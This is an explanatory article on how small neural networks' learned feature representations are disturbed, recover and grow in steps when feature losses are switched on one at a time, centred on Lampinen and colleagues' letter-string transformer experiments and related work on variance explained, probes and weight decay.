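# Interference, decay and recovery when features are added one at a time in neural network training

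## Features, losses and what is measured

A neural network is a layered calculation that depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower a loss, a number that measures the network's errors. A single network can be trained to predict several properties of the same input, each with its own loss, and the experimenter decides when training starts to include each loss.

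In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) switched on the losses one after another and found that new additions disturbed the properties the network had already learned. These earlier properties then recovered, and sometimes shrank a little towards the end of a stage. Over the whole run, their measured share of the network's internal activity still tended to rise in steps. The old losses stayed on throughout, unlike in catastrophic forgetting, where old skills collapse when training moves on to new ones.

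### A network that answers questions about letters

In the letter task from that work, the input is a string of 40 letters from A to I, split into eight chunks of five. Each chunk has one yes/no question, whose answer depends on the first one to four letters of the chunk; the rest are noise. If the target is A, B, C, D, the easiest kind of question is whether the chunk begins with exactly those letters. A harder one is whether all but one of them match, and the hardest is whether the number of matches is odd. For a chunk that begins A, B, C, F, the answers are no, yes and yes.

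A *feature* is a yes-or-no property of the input that the network has to output, such as whether the first chunk begins with A, B, C. Formally, it is a function f, with f(I) = 1 if the input I has the property and 0 if it does not. An *activation* is the number that a single unit computes, and a *representation*, φ(I), is the list of activations that the input produces at one chosen layer. If that layer has 128 units, each input string corresponds to a point in a 128-dimensional space. The *readout* is the set of later weights used to compute the feature's value from that point.

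The *feature loss* Lᵢ scores the network's answer for feature i. For a yes/no question, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right answer. The loss is about 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.01 at 0.99. A probability of 0.6 counts as a correct answer but still gives a loss of 0.51. So a feature can reach 100% accuracy while its loss is still well above zero, and training keeps changing the weights to reduce that loss.

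Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) use "feature" more broadly in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, to mean any pattern in the data that a layer encodes, whether or not the network was trained to report it. The narrower sense has the advantage that the experimenter wrote the questions and knows the right answers.

### Adding a feature means raising its loss weight

Training needs a single number to lower, so the feature losses go into a weighted sum:

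L = c₁L₁ + c₂L₂ + … + c₈L₈

Setting the loss weight cᵢ to 0 leaves feature i out. The letters for that question are still in every string, but a wrong answer adds nothing to the loss. Adding the feature means raising cᵢ from 0 to 1, either at once or gradually (Lampinen and colleagues spread each change over 100 passes through the training data).

The gradient of a loss is the direction in which small changes to the weights raise it fastest. Because L is a weighted sum of the feature losses, its gradient is the same weighted sum of their gradients, so cᵢ changes the length of feature i's contribution but not its direction. Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025), in *AutoScale*, note this about weighted sums of task losses in general. If the gradients of two feature losses point in nearly opposite directions, they conflict for any positive c₁ and c₂, and the choice of values only determines which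 loss falls and which rises.

The schedule of the loss weights defines the training regime. With three features and three stages, the weights (c₁, c₂, c₃) run like this:

| Regime | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All losses on from the start | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Incremental joint training | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Sequential fine-tuning | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |

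Researchers normally study catastrophic forgetting under sequential fine-tuning, where nothing in L opposes a change that ruins feature 1 once c₁ drops to 0. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) stress in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that limited network capacity is not the cause, since the same network learns both tasks if training interleaves them. In incremental joint training, by contrast, damage to feature 1 raises L₁, and the gradient of L₁ then opposes the damage.

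*Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven, 2023) uses the term "incremental joint training" for training on the sum of the new loss and the old one. Each increment in that paper is a new set of images. In the letter example, the strings stay the same and only the list of scored questions grows, so results from one setting might not carry over to the other.

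The two staged regimes also seem to differ in more than forgetting. Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, split image datasets at random into four parts, trained on one part at a time, and stored a frozen copy of the network after every stage, so later stages could not erase earlier learning. The pooled copies still did worse than one network under incremental joint training. They attribute the remaining gap to training on all the data together, which lets training favour features useful across all of it.

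### What one training step does

Gradient descent moves the weights, written θ, a short way against the gradient:

θ ← θ − α∇L

The learning rate α sets the length of the step. A weight whose gradient is zero stays where it is.

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced an optimizer that rescales the step for each weight separately:

θ ← θ − α · m / (√v + ε)

Here m is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. (The full rule also corrects both averages for starting at zero.) If a gradient keeps the same sign and size, m/√v is close to 1, and the weight moves by about α per step whatever the gradient's size. Multiplying the whole loss by 100 therefore doesn't change the weight updates, apart from the effect of ε.

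The choice of optimizer matters when the weight c of a new loss rises slowly. Suppose the gradients of the old features have almost vanished by the time the new loss is introduced at c = 0.01. Gradient descent would then take steps a hundred times shorter than at c = 1, while Adam would take steps of about the same length in both cases once v, its running average of squared gradients, has adjusted. This is calculated from the formula, not measured. In practice the old losses leave some noisy gradient, which keeps v larger, and at the default settings v reflects roughly the last thousand steps. A slow ramp is therefore probably gentler than the formula alone implies, but less gentle than the value of c suggests.

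Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, kept this shrinkage apart from Adam's rescaling, and called the result AdamW:

θ ← (1 − αλ)θ − α · m / (√v + ε)

They wrote the shrinkage factor without the learning rate. The software library PyTorch instead multiplies λ by the learning rate α, and *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) does the same. With α = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, the product αλ removes one part in 100,000 of each weight per step.

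Before AdamW, the common practice was to add a penalty on squared weights to the loss. Adam also divides this penalty's gradient by √v, so weights with a history of large gradients shrink less than others. AdamW shrinks all weights at the same rate, including those whose loss gradient is zero. Lampinen and colleagues trained their letter-string networks with AdamW, so a weight that supports an old feature in those networks keeps its size only if a loss gradient offsets the decay.

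### Variance explained

Losses and accuracies describe the network's answers. To describe the representation itself, Lampinen and colleagues measured how much of its variation a single feature accounts for. They ran a validation set of inputs through the network, subtracted the mean representation, and fitted a linear regression that predicts the activation of every unit from the feature's value. They then applied the fitted regression to a separate test set:

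R² = 1 − (mean squared distance between φ(I) and its prediction) / (mean squared length of φ(I))

For a yes/no feature, the regression predicts the average representation of the yes strings for every yes string, and the average representation of the no strings for every no string. Variance explained is high when these two averages are far apart relative to the spread of the representations around them.

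A layer with two units illustrates the calculation. Let a be +1 if the answer to one question is yes and −1 if it is no, let b do the same for another question, and let the four combinations be equally common. Suppose training produces φ = (3a, b). The strings fall on the corners of a rectangle: (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The mean is at the origin and every corner has a squared length of 9 + 1 = 10, so the total variance is 10. Given a, the best prediction of φ is (3a, 0), with squared error 1, so R² = 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. Given b, the best prediction is (0, b), with squared error 9, so R² = 1 − 9/10 = 0.1.

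These two shares add up to 1 because a and b are independent and nothing else affects the units. If the features were correlated, the regressions would count some of the variance twice, so Lampinen and colleagues built datasets with independent features. R² can also be negative if a regression from the validation set generalizes poorly to the test set.

A feature's share of the variance also depends on the total variance, which is the denominator. If the first unit's response doubles to 6a, the share of b drops from 10% to 1/37, or under 3%, though the layer encodes b exactly as before. For curves over training, the 2024 experiments divided by the total variance at the end of training at every time point, which affects the shape of the curves.

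### Accuracy, probes and variance can disagree

Output accuracy is the fraction of held-out strings for which the network's own readout gives the right answer. To bypass that readout, a researcher can freeze the network and train a linear probe, which is a new linear model that predicts the feature from the network's representation. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced this method.

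A probe predicts a feature from a layer's activations, while the variance-explained regression predicts the activations from features. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) describes the same distinction in brain research, where a decoding model predicts stimulus properties from brain responses and an encoding model predicts brain responses from stimulus properties. A probe can give zero weight to every direction unrelated to its feature, but variance explained is a fraction of all the variation in the layer, so unrelated variation lowers it.

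In the two-unit layer both features are perfectly readable: the sign of the first activation gives a, and the sign of the second gives b. Yet b explains a tenth of the variance. Now keep the network's readout for b fixed at "sign of the second activation" and change the representation:

| Representation | Output accuracy for b | Probe accuracy for b | Variance explained by b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
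| (3a, b) | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| (3a, 0.1b) | 100% | 100% | 0.1% |
| (−b, 3a) | 50% | 100% | 10% |
| (3a, 0) | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Shrinking b to a tenth of its strength does not reduce accuracy, at least in a layer without noise. The representation (−b, 3a) is the original rectangle after a quarter turn. It keeps all the information about b, but the old readout now returns a, which agrees with b half the time. Masip and colleagues call this readout misalignment, and realigning the readout fixes it. They measure the representation by allocated capacity, a score from 0 to 1 for how exclusively a direction belongs to one feature. In every row but the last, this score is 1 for b because the directions for a and b stay at right angles. Like accuracy, it does not change when b shrinks.

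Trained networks show the same gap between accuracy and variance. Lampinen and colleagues trained a small network on vectors of zeros and ones to output an easy feature, the value of one input, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other inputs is odd. It reached perfect test accuracy on both. *Representation biases*, the follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the layer just before the output, and the hard one around 5%. When the experimenters kept only the two directions of greatest variance in that layer, accuracy on the hard feature fell to chance, while accuracy on the easy one stayed perfect.

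They also pushed the representations along each feature's direction. A push along either direction could flip the network's answers for that feature without changing its answers for the other, unless the push was extremely large. The hard feature needed a much smaller push. In the two-unit layer, likewise, a shift of just over 1 flips b, while flipping a takes a shift of just over 3. A feature with low variance can still be important, but a smaller disturbance is enough to flip it.

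Probe accuracy has a different weakness. In the same small-network experiments, a linear predictor recovered the easy feature from an *untrained* network with at least 98% accuracy, because the value of one input survives a few layers of random weights. A successful probe means that later units could read the feature, as Kriegeskorte and Douglas explain, but it doesn't show that they do. A probe also has one adjustable number per unit, so it can fit chance patterns in its training examples and needs to be tested on new inputs.

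Linear probes and variance explained can also both miss a feature that the network later reports correctly. Suppose a layer represents two yes/no facts separately, φ = (u, v), and the feature is whether u and v differ. The strings where they differ and the strings where they match have the same average representation, so the variance explained is 0, and a linear probe can get at most three of the four combinations right. A later nonlinear layer can still compute the answer without error. Lampinen and colleagues give homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data that stays encrypted, as the extreme case of using information that can't be read linearly. In the last layer, only a linear readout remains before the output, so perfect accuracy guarantees that a linear probe can succeed there. A low reading in an early layer is therefore weaker evidence that a feature is missing than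 the same reading in the last layer.

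## The experiment that adds one feature loss at a time

Lampinen and colleagues trained a small transformer on the letter task, with eight questions. They cover the one-at-a-time experiment in only two paragraphs and a figure in an appendix, so several details of the set-up described here come from the paper's general methods. The rest of the paper is mostly about networks that train on all their features from the start.

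### The questions and the network

Four of the questions ask for an exact match with a target of one, two, three or four letters. Three more ask whether all but one of the letters match a target of two, three or four letters, and the last asks whether the number of matches with a four-letter target is odd. Together, the eight questions depend on 23 of the 40 letters in a string.

Purely random strings would make poor training data here because a given four-letter target would rarely start a given chunk. It would do so in one string out of 9⁴ = 6,561 on average, or two or three times in the training set of 16,384 strings. Lampinen and colleagues therefore chose the answers first, then redrew the relevant letters of each chunk until they matched those answers. As a result, yes and no are equally common for every question, and the answers are independent of one another.

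This kind of transformer has an *encoder* and a *decoder*, each with four layers. The encoder turns each input letter into a vector of 128 numbers, and its layers update every vector with a weighted mixture of the others, an operation called attention. The decoder answers the eight questions in sequence, with one output position for each. At each position it reads from the encoder's vectors and from its own earlier positions. Each half applies the same weights at every position, so the weights that produce the first answer also produce the eighth.

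Lampinen and colleagues shuffled the order of the answers for each run because position matters. In 128 transformers that trained on all eight losses from the start, features earlier in the output sequence generally explained more variance in the decoder. Position had little effect in the encoder. It is unclear whether the one-at-a-time runs added the losses in the same order as the answers. If they did, the first feature would benefit both from being trained first and from coming first in the output, and the curves would not show how much each contributed.

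### How the losses came on

For the letter tasks, the learning rate was 10⁻⁵ and each batch held 512 strings, so one pass through the training data took 32 steps. Raising a new loss weight over 100 passes therefore took 3,200 steps.

AdamW can move a weight by about the learning rate at every step if the gradient keeps its sign, which adds up to 0.032 over the 3,200 steps of the ramp. Initial weights in a layer with 128 inputs commonly have a size of 1/√128, or about 0.09, so a typical weight could change by about a third during the ramp. This is an upper estimate from the settings, and nobody measured how far the weights moved. The estimate makes it less surprising that the new losses caused disturbances despite the ramp.

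Lampinen and colleagues seem to have used incremental joint training, keeping the old losses on as they added each new one, though they never say so outright. They describe training "with one feature enabled at a time", which could also mean that each loss replaced the one before. But they also write of "adding the loss on the new feature", and their introduction describes the learning-order experiments as training a network on feature A and then training it to compute feature B additionally. Recovery fits this reading too, since an old loss that is still on trains the network to restore a damaged feature.

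### Measuring the encoder and the decoder

The two halves of the network need different measurements. For the encoder, Lampinen and colleagues joined the final vectors of all input positions into one list. With 40 letters and 128 numbers per letter, the list has 5,120 entries. They computed how much of the list's variance each of the eight features explained.

In the decoder, they measured each feature at its own output position, in the 128 activations just before the output. If the network answers the exact-match question third and the odd-count question fifth, the variance explained by exact matches is measured in the vector at position 3, and the variance explained by odd counts in the vector at position 5. These vectors are different even for the same input string.

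So two decoder features share weights more than they share an activation vector. If exact matches lose variance when the loss for odd counts is turned on, a change in the shared weights is a more plausible explanation than two features competing for space in the same 128 numbers. Every decoder weight that the new loss adjusts also acts at position 3, whereas competition for space would require the network to compute odd counts at position 3 too, where they aren't needed. The positions are not completely separate, however, because they all read the same encoder output and later positions can read from earlier ones.

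The transformers that learned all the features at once serve as a baseline. In their encoders, no feature explained much of the variance, but features explained more of it when they were simpler or depended on more letters. In their decoders, simpler features also explained more variance, as in the small network with one easy and one hard feature, but the number of letters had a less regular effect.

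The low values in the encoder are probably to be expected, because its 5,120 numbers also reflect the noise letters and the other seven chunks. If each chunk contributed an equal and separate part of the variance, a feature that accounted for everything in its own chunk would explain only one eighth of the total, or 12.5%. A yes/no answer accounts for much less, because many letter combinations give the same answer.

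### What happened as features were added

In the encoder, the features learned early kept their advantage. The ranking of features by variance explained changed relatively little once the network had learned the first few. Learning order left a bias in both halves of the transformer, with a stronger one in the encoder.

The decoder was much less stable. Each new loss interfered substantially with the features already there, and the interference grew with each addition. The old features recovered afterwards, and there was also some decay towards the end of a stage. The size of the bias between features seemed to depend on which feature the network was learning at each stage.

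Variance explained nevertheless drifted upwards over the whole run, in the staircase pattern. Features the network had completely learned continued to gain variance as others were added. Features tended to gain variance even before their loss was turned on.

Lampinen and colleagues describe these findings qualitatively, without stating how deep the drops were, how long recovery took or how much variance the decay removed. The curves are averages over 48 runs with different random seeds, so a modest dip could come from a small drop in most runs or a large drop in a few. Most learning curves in the paper have 95% confidence intervals, but the caption for these curves mentions only the averages.

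They also don't say whether the interference made the network's answers worse. The drops in the decoder could mean that the network failed to answer old questions, or only that some features changed in strength while the network still reported them correctly, as with the shrunken feature in the two-unit layer.

The curves are also divided by the total variance at the end of training, so a curve can rise because the whole representation is growing, even if the feature's current share stays the same. For the small network with one easy and one hard feature, they also plotted each feature's share of the current variance and found similar biases. They don't show this comparison for the one-at-a-time runs.

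### Observations and conjectures

Lampinen and colleagues offer explanations for some of these observations, with varying confidence:

| Observation | Explanation offered | How firmly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The encoder's ranking changes little after the first few features | The encoder's output is already good enough for the remaining questions | "One possible explanation" |
| Old decoder features drop when a new loss comes on, more so each time | None | |
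| Old decoder features recover | None | |
| Decoder features decay late in a stage | Weight decay | "likely" |
| Features gain variance before their own loss is on | All output positions share the same processing | Stated as the reason |
| Learned features gain variance in steps | Shared weights | "may also contribute" |

Lampinen and colleagues do not report ablations for any of these explanations, meaning runs that remove one ingredient to see whether the effect disappears. If weight decay causes the late-stage decline, most of that decline should disappear in a run without weight decay. If shared decoder weights produce the staircase, giving each output position its own decoder weights should flatten it. The omission matters because either run could have contradicted the explanation it tests.

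The conjecture about the encoder could be tested just as directly by freezing the encoder after the third feature. Random weights already preserve a good deal of information about the letters, and training on the first few features may make the rest accessible enough for the decoder to learn them without further changes to the encoder. If so, the network would still learn the other five features. If it failed to learn them, the encoder must have kept changing when it was not frozen, in ways that the ranking does not capture. The ranking could stay the same despite such changes because all the features could grow or shrink together.

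The weight-decay explanation is also incomplete. The hyperparameter table lists AdamW and its learning rate but not the weight-decay coefficient, so readers cannot calculate how much shrinkage to expect in a stage.

### Learning order in a simpler network

Each stage of the transformer experiment changes many things, but Lampinen and colleagues also ran a much cleaner test of learning order, with only two features and two orders. They used the small network with the easy one-input feature and the hard odd-sum feature. The network is a multilayer perceptron, in which every unit receives input from all the units in the previous layer. It had four hidden layers of 256, 128, 64 and 64 units, and both features shared the last one, just before the output. They trained it by plain gradient descent, using all 4,096 training examples at every step.

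Ten networks trained on both losses from the start. Others learned one feature until training had converged and only then began on the other. (The paper is not quite consistent about the inputs. The main text gives vectors of 32 values, the appendix 64, and the appendix adds that the main experiments copied the easy input into four places. A separate comparison found that the copying widened the gap between the features only slightly.)

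Training the easy feature first made almost no difference, which makes sense because the network learns it first anyway. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap in variance explained, but the easy feature still explained more at the end. In the learning curves, the hard feature was ahead during pretraining, but the easy feature quickly overtook it once the network began training on both.

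One reason is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways, and the yes/no value of the feature captures only part of what each way adds to the representation. Take XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs X and Y is 1. A layer could contain a unit for "X or Y" and a unit for "X and Y", and the network could answer yes when the OR unit is on and the AND unit is off. Or the layer could contain a unit for "X but not Y" and a unit for "Y but not X", with a yes when either is on:

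| X, Y | XOR | Activations (OR, AND) | Activations (only X, only Y) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | no | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 1, 0 | yes | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 0, 1 | yes | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1, 1 | no | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

Every unit in this table is there to compute XOR, but if the four combinations of X and Y are equally common, the value of XOR explains only a third of the variance in either layer. In the layer with OR and AND units, the other two thirds come from the distance between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the two cases where XOR is false. In the other layer, they come from the distance between (0, 1) and (1, 0), the two cases where XOR is true. The exact combination of X and Y explains all the variance in both layers.

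Lampinen and colleagues therefore repeated the regressions for a range of hard features, starting from a simple AND, with every combination of the hard feature's inputs as a separate label. Four inputs give 16 labels instead of a yes or no. The easy feature still explained far more variance when the network had learned both features together, but the gap disappeared when it had learned the hard one first. In some of those cases, the hard feature's inputs explained slightly more variance than the easy feature.

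The comparison slightly favors the hard feature, because sixteen labels can fit more of the variation in a layer than two can, whether or not the network has learned anything from them. Before any training, the combinations of hard inputs already explained more variance than the easy feature did. But this can't account for the whole result, since the same way of counting left a large gap when the two features trained together. The gap closed when this wider count was combined with the reversed order.

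The wider count also revealed a pattern resembling the staircase. The variance due to the hard inputs grew further in the later phase of training, as the easy feature's variance did in the networks that learned it first. A multilayer perceptron has no output positions that could share weights, so this kind of growth does not depend on such sharing.

In some architectures, the feature learned first does not always end up explaining the most variance. Lampinen and colleagues also trained ResNets, image networks with shortcut connections between layers, to report the colour, texture and shape of an object. The ResNets learned colour first, and colour briefly explained the most variance, but shape, which they learned last, soon overtook it. When the image contained other objects and each question had only two possible answers, the bias moved back towards colour and texture.

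### Replications and later work

No replication of the one-at-a-time transformer runs appears to have been published by December 2026. The only code Lampinen and colleagues link to is a notebook for the basic result with one easy and one hard feature. Anyone repeating the transformer runs would have to rebuild them and guess the weight-decay coefficient and the exact shape of the ramp.

In their 2025 follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues return to the perceptron experiment and conclude that learning order and the variety of ways to represent a hard feature together explain most of the gap. They do not discuss the one-at-a-time runs, but they report that the biases generally persist with weight decay and other regularization. That result concerns the difference between easy and hard features, so it does not directly show whether weight decay causes the decline late in a stage.

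*Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (Nam, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) independently supports the link between early learning and a larger share of the network. The researchers studied a small network that predicts properties of 350 animals. It has 36 tasks, each covering one class of properties, and a layer that encodes the current task. They set different subsets of the units in that layer to zero and recorded which subsets still allowed correct answers. Tasks that the network began to learn earlier relied on more units. In absolute value, the order of learning correlated at 0.71 and 0.75 with two measures of this reliance, compared with 0.57 for the plain sum of activations.

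This result is useful because a unit counts only if removing it affects the answers, so the result does not depend on variance explained. It is still a correlation, because Nam and colleagues observed the order in which the network learned the tasks but did not set it. The early tasks may have differed from the late ones in other ways, such as being easier. The 2024 pretraining experiments are stronger on this point because the experimenters chose the order.

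In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) tested how long the effect of early training order lasts, using pairs of image networks with identical starting weights. One network in each pair learned the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned them in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits with the same examples in the same sequence. Mutlu compared their representations using centered kernel alignment, a similarity measure, and reported the distance from perfect agreement, so 0 means the representations match.

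In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks were over 97% accurate and within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Their representations were still 0.139 apart on average, and they disagreed on about 3% of the test images. In a longer run with five pairs, the distance was 0.190 after 50,000 steps of shared training. New linear probes trained on plenty of labelled examples identified the digits almost equally well from both networks, so neither had lost the information.

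The lasting difference between the pairs is consistent with a lingering bias in the transformer's encoder, but the two experiments have very different designs. Mutlu switched the old digits off while the network learned the new ones, which is sequential fine-tuning, and turned them all on only in the last phase. He also trained without weight decay, which might have reduced the difference. His measure compares whole representations, so it doesn't show which digits gained or lost strength.

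The effect of model size is also an open question, since a transformer of width 128 is tiny by current standards. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) compares perceptrons of different sizes that learn one data distribution and then another. The experimenters ranked the hidden units by activity after each phase and measured how much the most active units overlapped between phases. Small networks reused the most units from the first phase, and their early training also did the most harm to their later learning. If the same holds for interference with old features, larger transformers might show smaller drops than the one in the letter task. The 2024 experiments offer only indirect evidence. In perceptrons that learned an easy and a hard feature together, width had little effect on the gap between the two features, while greater depth tended to widen it.

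## Why measured feature content rises in steps

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that shared weights may contribute to the staircase pattern, in which fully learned features keep gaining variance as new losses are added. Alternatively, learning a harder feature might enlarge an easier one even in a network without output positions, or the curve might rise only because its denominator shrinks. The last explanation is the easiest to check because it only takes arithmetic.

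### The choice of denominator

For example, a layer might have two units, φ = (a₁x, a₂y), where x and y are independent features with values of +1 and −1. Feature x contributes a variance of a₁² and feature y contributes a₂². At first the network has learned only x, so a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0. As it learns y, a₂ rises to 1, while a₁ grows to 1.5 in the first row below and stays at 1 in the second.

| Strength of x | Variance from x | Total variance | Share of final total | Share of current total |
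| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 → 1.5 | 1 → 2.25 | 1 → 3.25 | 0.31 → 0.69 | 1.00 → 0.69 |
| 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 2 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 1.00 → 0.50 |

The final total is one fixed number per run, so dividing by it rescales the curve without changing its shape. If x doesn't grow, its curve is flat. Dividing by the current total instead gives a falling curve in both rows, even though the variance of x more than doubles in the first. Lampinen and colleagues state that their training curves use the final total, so a staircase in those curves means that absolute variance grew.

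Their wording is ambiguous. They say they replace the total in the denominator of R² with the final total, which taken literally gives 1 − (current error / final total). Feature x would then start at 1 − 0/3.25 = 1 and fall to 0.69, and an untrained layer with tiny activations would score close to 1 on every feature. Since their plots show a gradual increase, they presumably divided the explained variance by the final total, as in the table.

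Real growth doesn't have to change what the network computes, though. The perceptrons in the same work used leaky rectifiers, which pass positive inputs unchanged and multiply negative ones by 0.01. Multiplying all the weights and biases going into the last hidden layer by 1.5 and dividing the weights coming out of it by 1.5 leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but makes every feature's absolute variance in that layer 2.25 times as large.

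### Growth in multilayer perceptrons

The best evidence for real growth comes from the perceptrons that learned the easy one-input feature and the hard odd-sum feature together. On average over ten runs, they mastered the easy feature almost at once, but its variance kept rising long afterwards, especially while accuracy on the hard feature was improving fastest. Lampinen and colleagues describe this as a "cooperative pressure" that inflates the easy feature. Both losses were applied throughout training, so only the timing links this growth to the hard feature. The easy feature's variance grew similarly in the runs that trained it first, which are closer to the staged experiment.

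They don't explain where the pressure comes from. One simple possibility is that the two features share units. Suppose a unit in an earlier layer carries x + 0.2h, where x is the easy feature and h is a signal the network needs for the hard one. Raising the unit's outgoing weight from 1 to 1.5 raises h's contribution from 0.2 to 0.3 and also multiplies the variance of x in the next layer by 2.25. A stronger x signal doesn't make the easy answer worse, so the easy feature's loss does little to oppose the change.

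Measurements of single units fit this account. For one perceptron, Lampinen and colleagues plotted the unnormalized variance in each of the 64 units of the last hidden layer. The units that ended up with the most variance for the hard feature had started with the most variance for the easy one, and their easy-feature variance grew as the network learned the hard feature. But a few units that had started with at least as much signal about the hard inputs as about the easy ones became somewhat more selective for the hard inputs.

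Many units also carried some signal about other inputs, and that signal grew too. Larger weights may amplify everything a unit carries, useful or not, but chance correlations in the training data could also explain the growth. The plots support the averages but add little independent evidence because they cover only one run.

Lampinen and colleagues also trained perceptrons on 128 datasets, each with four features drawn at random from five of varying difficulty. The more hard features a dataset contained, the more variance the simpler ones explained. Additional simple features reduced the variance explained by harder ones. Features of intermediate difficulty, such as XOR, increased the variance explained by simpler features but reduced it for features that were equally or more complex.

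This evidence for a staircase is weaker than it looks. The comparison uses networks at the end of training, when the final and current totals are the same, so it shows each feature's share of the total rather than its absolute growth. An easy feature's share can be larger just because the other features are weaker. Each network also had exactly four features, so each additional hard feature replaced another feature, possibly an easy one that had been suppressing the rest. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate inflation from suppression here. The hardest feature also generalized reliably only when the other three were all linear, so some of these networks had not really learned it.

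A feature that a network has already learned doesn't always grow when the network learns a harder one. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained networks on a single label that an easy feature predicted weakly (a predictivity of 0.65) and a hard feature predicted well (0.9). The networks learned the easy feature first. As they learned the hard one, the easy feature became less decodable from their representations, though decoding stayed above chance. The hard feature made the easy one partly redundant in that task, whereas in the 2024 experiments every feature has its own loss and no other feature can take its place.

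### Growth with no new feature

A mastered feature can also grow when nothing new is added. The loss for a yes/no question is log(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the network's score (logit) in favour of the right answer. No finite z brings this loss to zero. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) analyses a small network that classifies four data points correctly. Scaling up some of its weights by a factor τ leaves its answers unchanged but gives a loss of log(1 + e^(−τ/√2)), which falls from 0.40 at τ = 1 to under 0.001 at τ = 10.

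Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found the same tendency during training. Once their perceptrons and one-layer transformer reached 100% training accuracy, the gradient pointed largely in the direction that scales up the logits, mostly by enlarging the weights along their existing direction. They usually trained without weight decay. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, show that weight decay and Adam's ε reach a balance that bounds logit growth after the network has memorized its training data.

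Some of the upward drift in the transformer runs may therefore come from the old losses alone. These should produce smooth growth that slows down, because their gradients shrink almost exponentially as z increases. That pattern fits the perceptrons poorly, since growth in the easy feature sped up again while they were learning the hard one. The slowdown is less certain for the transformer, because AdamW's step length depends much less on the size of the gradient, so growth might continue at a steadier pace.

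### Shared weights, and variance that rises early

If training on a new question strengthens the decoder weights that carry letter information towards the output, the signal at the old feature's position also gets stronger. Increasing a shared weight by 20% raises the variance it transmits by 44% at every position that uses it in the same way.

Shared weights also explain how a feature can gain variance before its own loss is turned on. The decoder already computes a vector at that feature's output position, using weights trained on the earlier questions.

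The construction of the letter strings probably makes the early rise larger. If the target is A, B, C, D, every yes string for the exact-match question begins with A, but only about 11% of the no strings do. Consider a unit that responds to an A in first place and to nothing else. It can't answer any of the four-letter questions, yet the answers explain a good part of its variance:

| Question about the four-letter target | Variance of the one-letter unit explained by the answer |
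| --- | --- |
| Do all four letters match? | 80% |
| Do all but one match? | 42% |
| Is the number of matches odd? | 9% |

These percentages follow from the sampling procedure and are not measurements of the trained network. Given them, an early rise is only weak evidence that the decoder has begun to compute the feature, because the decoder may just be passing on a few of the relevant letters.

The early rise is still better evidence for shared weights than the staircase is, because continued minimization of a feature's loss can't cause a rise while that loss is off. However, the shared weights could be in the encoder as well as the decoder.

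### Steps in a loss curve are something else

Loss curves can have steps too, with long plateaus between sudden drops. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) attributes this shape to saddles, points where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction.

The simplest case is a two-layer linear network whose target function splits into independent modes with strengths s₁ > s₂ > …. The network starts from small weights of size ε. Early in training, the weights for mode k grow roughly as e^(sₖt), so the strongest mode grows fastest. When it reaches full size, the others are at most of order ε^(1 − s₂/s₁), which is 0.01 if ε = 0.0001 and s₂ is half of s₁. The network then stays for a long time near a saddle where it computes only the first mode. The loss plateaus until the second mode is large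 enough to reduce it.

In the linear-network account, the set of losses is fixed, and the timing of the steps depends on the data and the initial weights. In the transformer runs, the experimenters chose when to add each loss, and adding one raises the total loss before training lowers it again. The two cases also differ in which features grow. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) describes a predictor that looks frozen near each saddle while the next mode grows from a tiny size, and the modes already learned stay unchanged. In the staircase pattern, the features that rise are the ones the network has already learned.

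The loss function probably explains part of this difference. Zhang and colleagues analyse squared error, which, unlike cross-entropy, has a finite target, so a learned mode that grew any further would increase the loss. They also find that networks with large random initial weights generally don't move from saddle to saddle, so stepwise loss curves are not universal either.

### Measurements that would separate the causes

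The published transformer curves can't tell the possible causes apart, but a few extra plots and runs could:

| Measurement | Informative result |
| --- | --- |
| Plot the old feature's absolute variance and the total variance separately | If the old feature's variance is flat, the steps come from the denominator |
| Stop adding losses after the third feature and train for just as long | If the old features rise by the same amount, new features are not needed |
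| Use separate decoder weights at each output position and freeze the encoder | If the steps shrink, shared weights carry the growth |
| From the same saved network, add either an easy or a hard question next | If the hard question produces a taller step, difficulty matters, as it seems to in perceptrons |

The last two rows test shared weights and growth driven by harder features, which can operate together. Training on a hard question may make the weights grow, and sharing may be how the larger weights reach the old feature's position. A similar mechanism could operate in a perceptron, where the two features share hidden layers.

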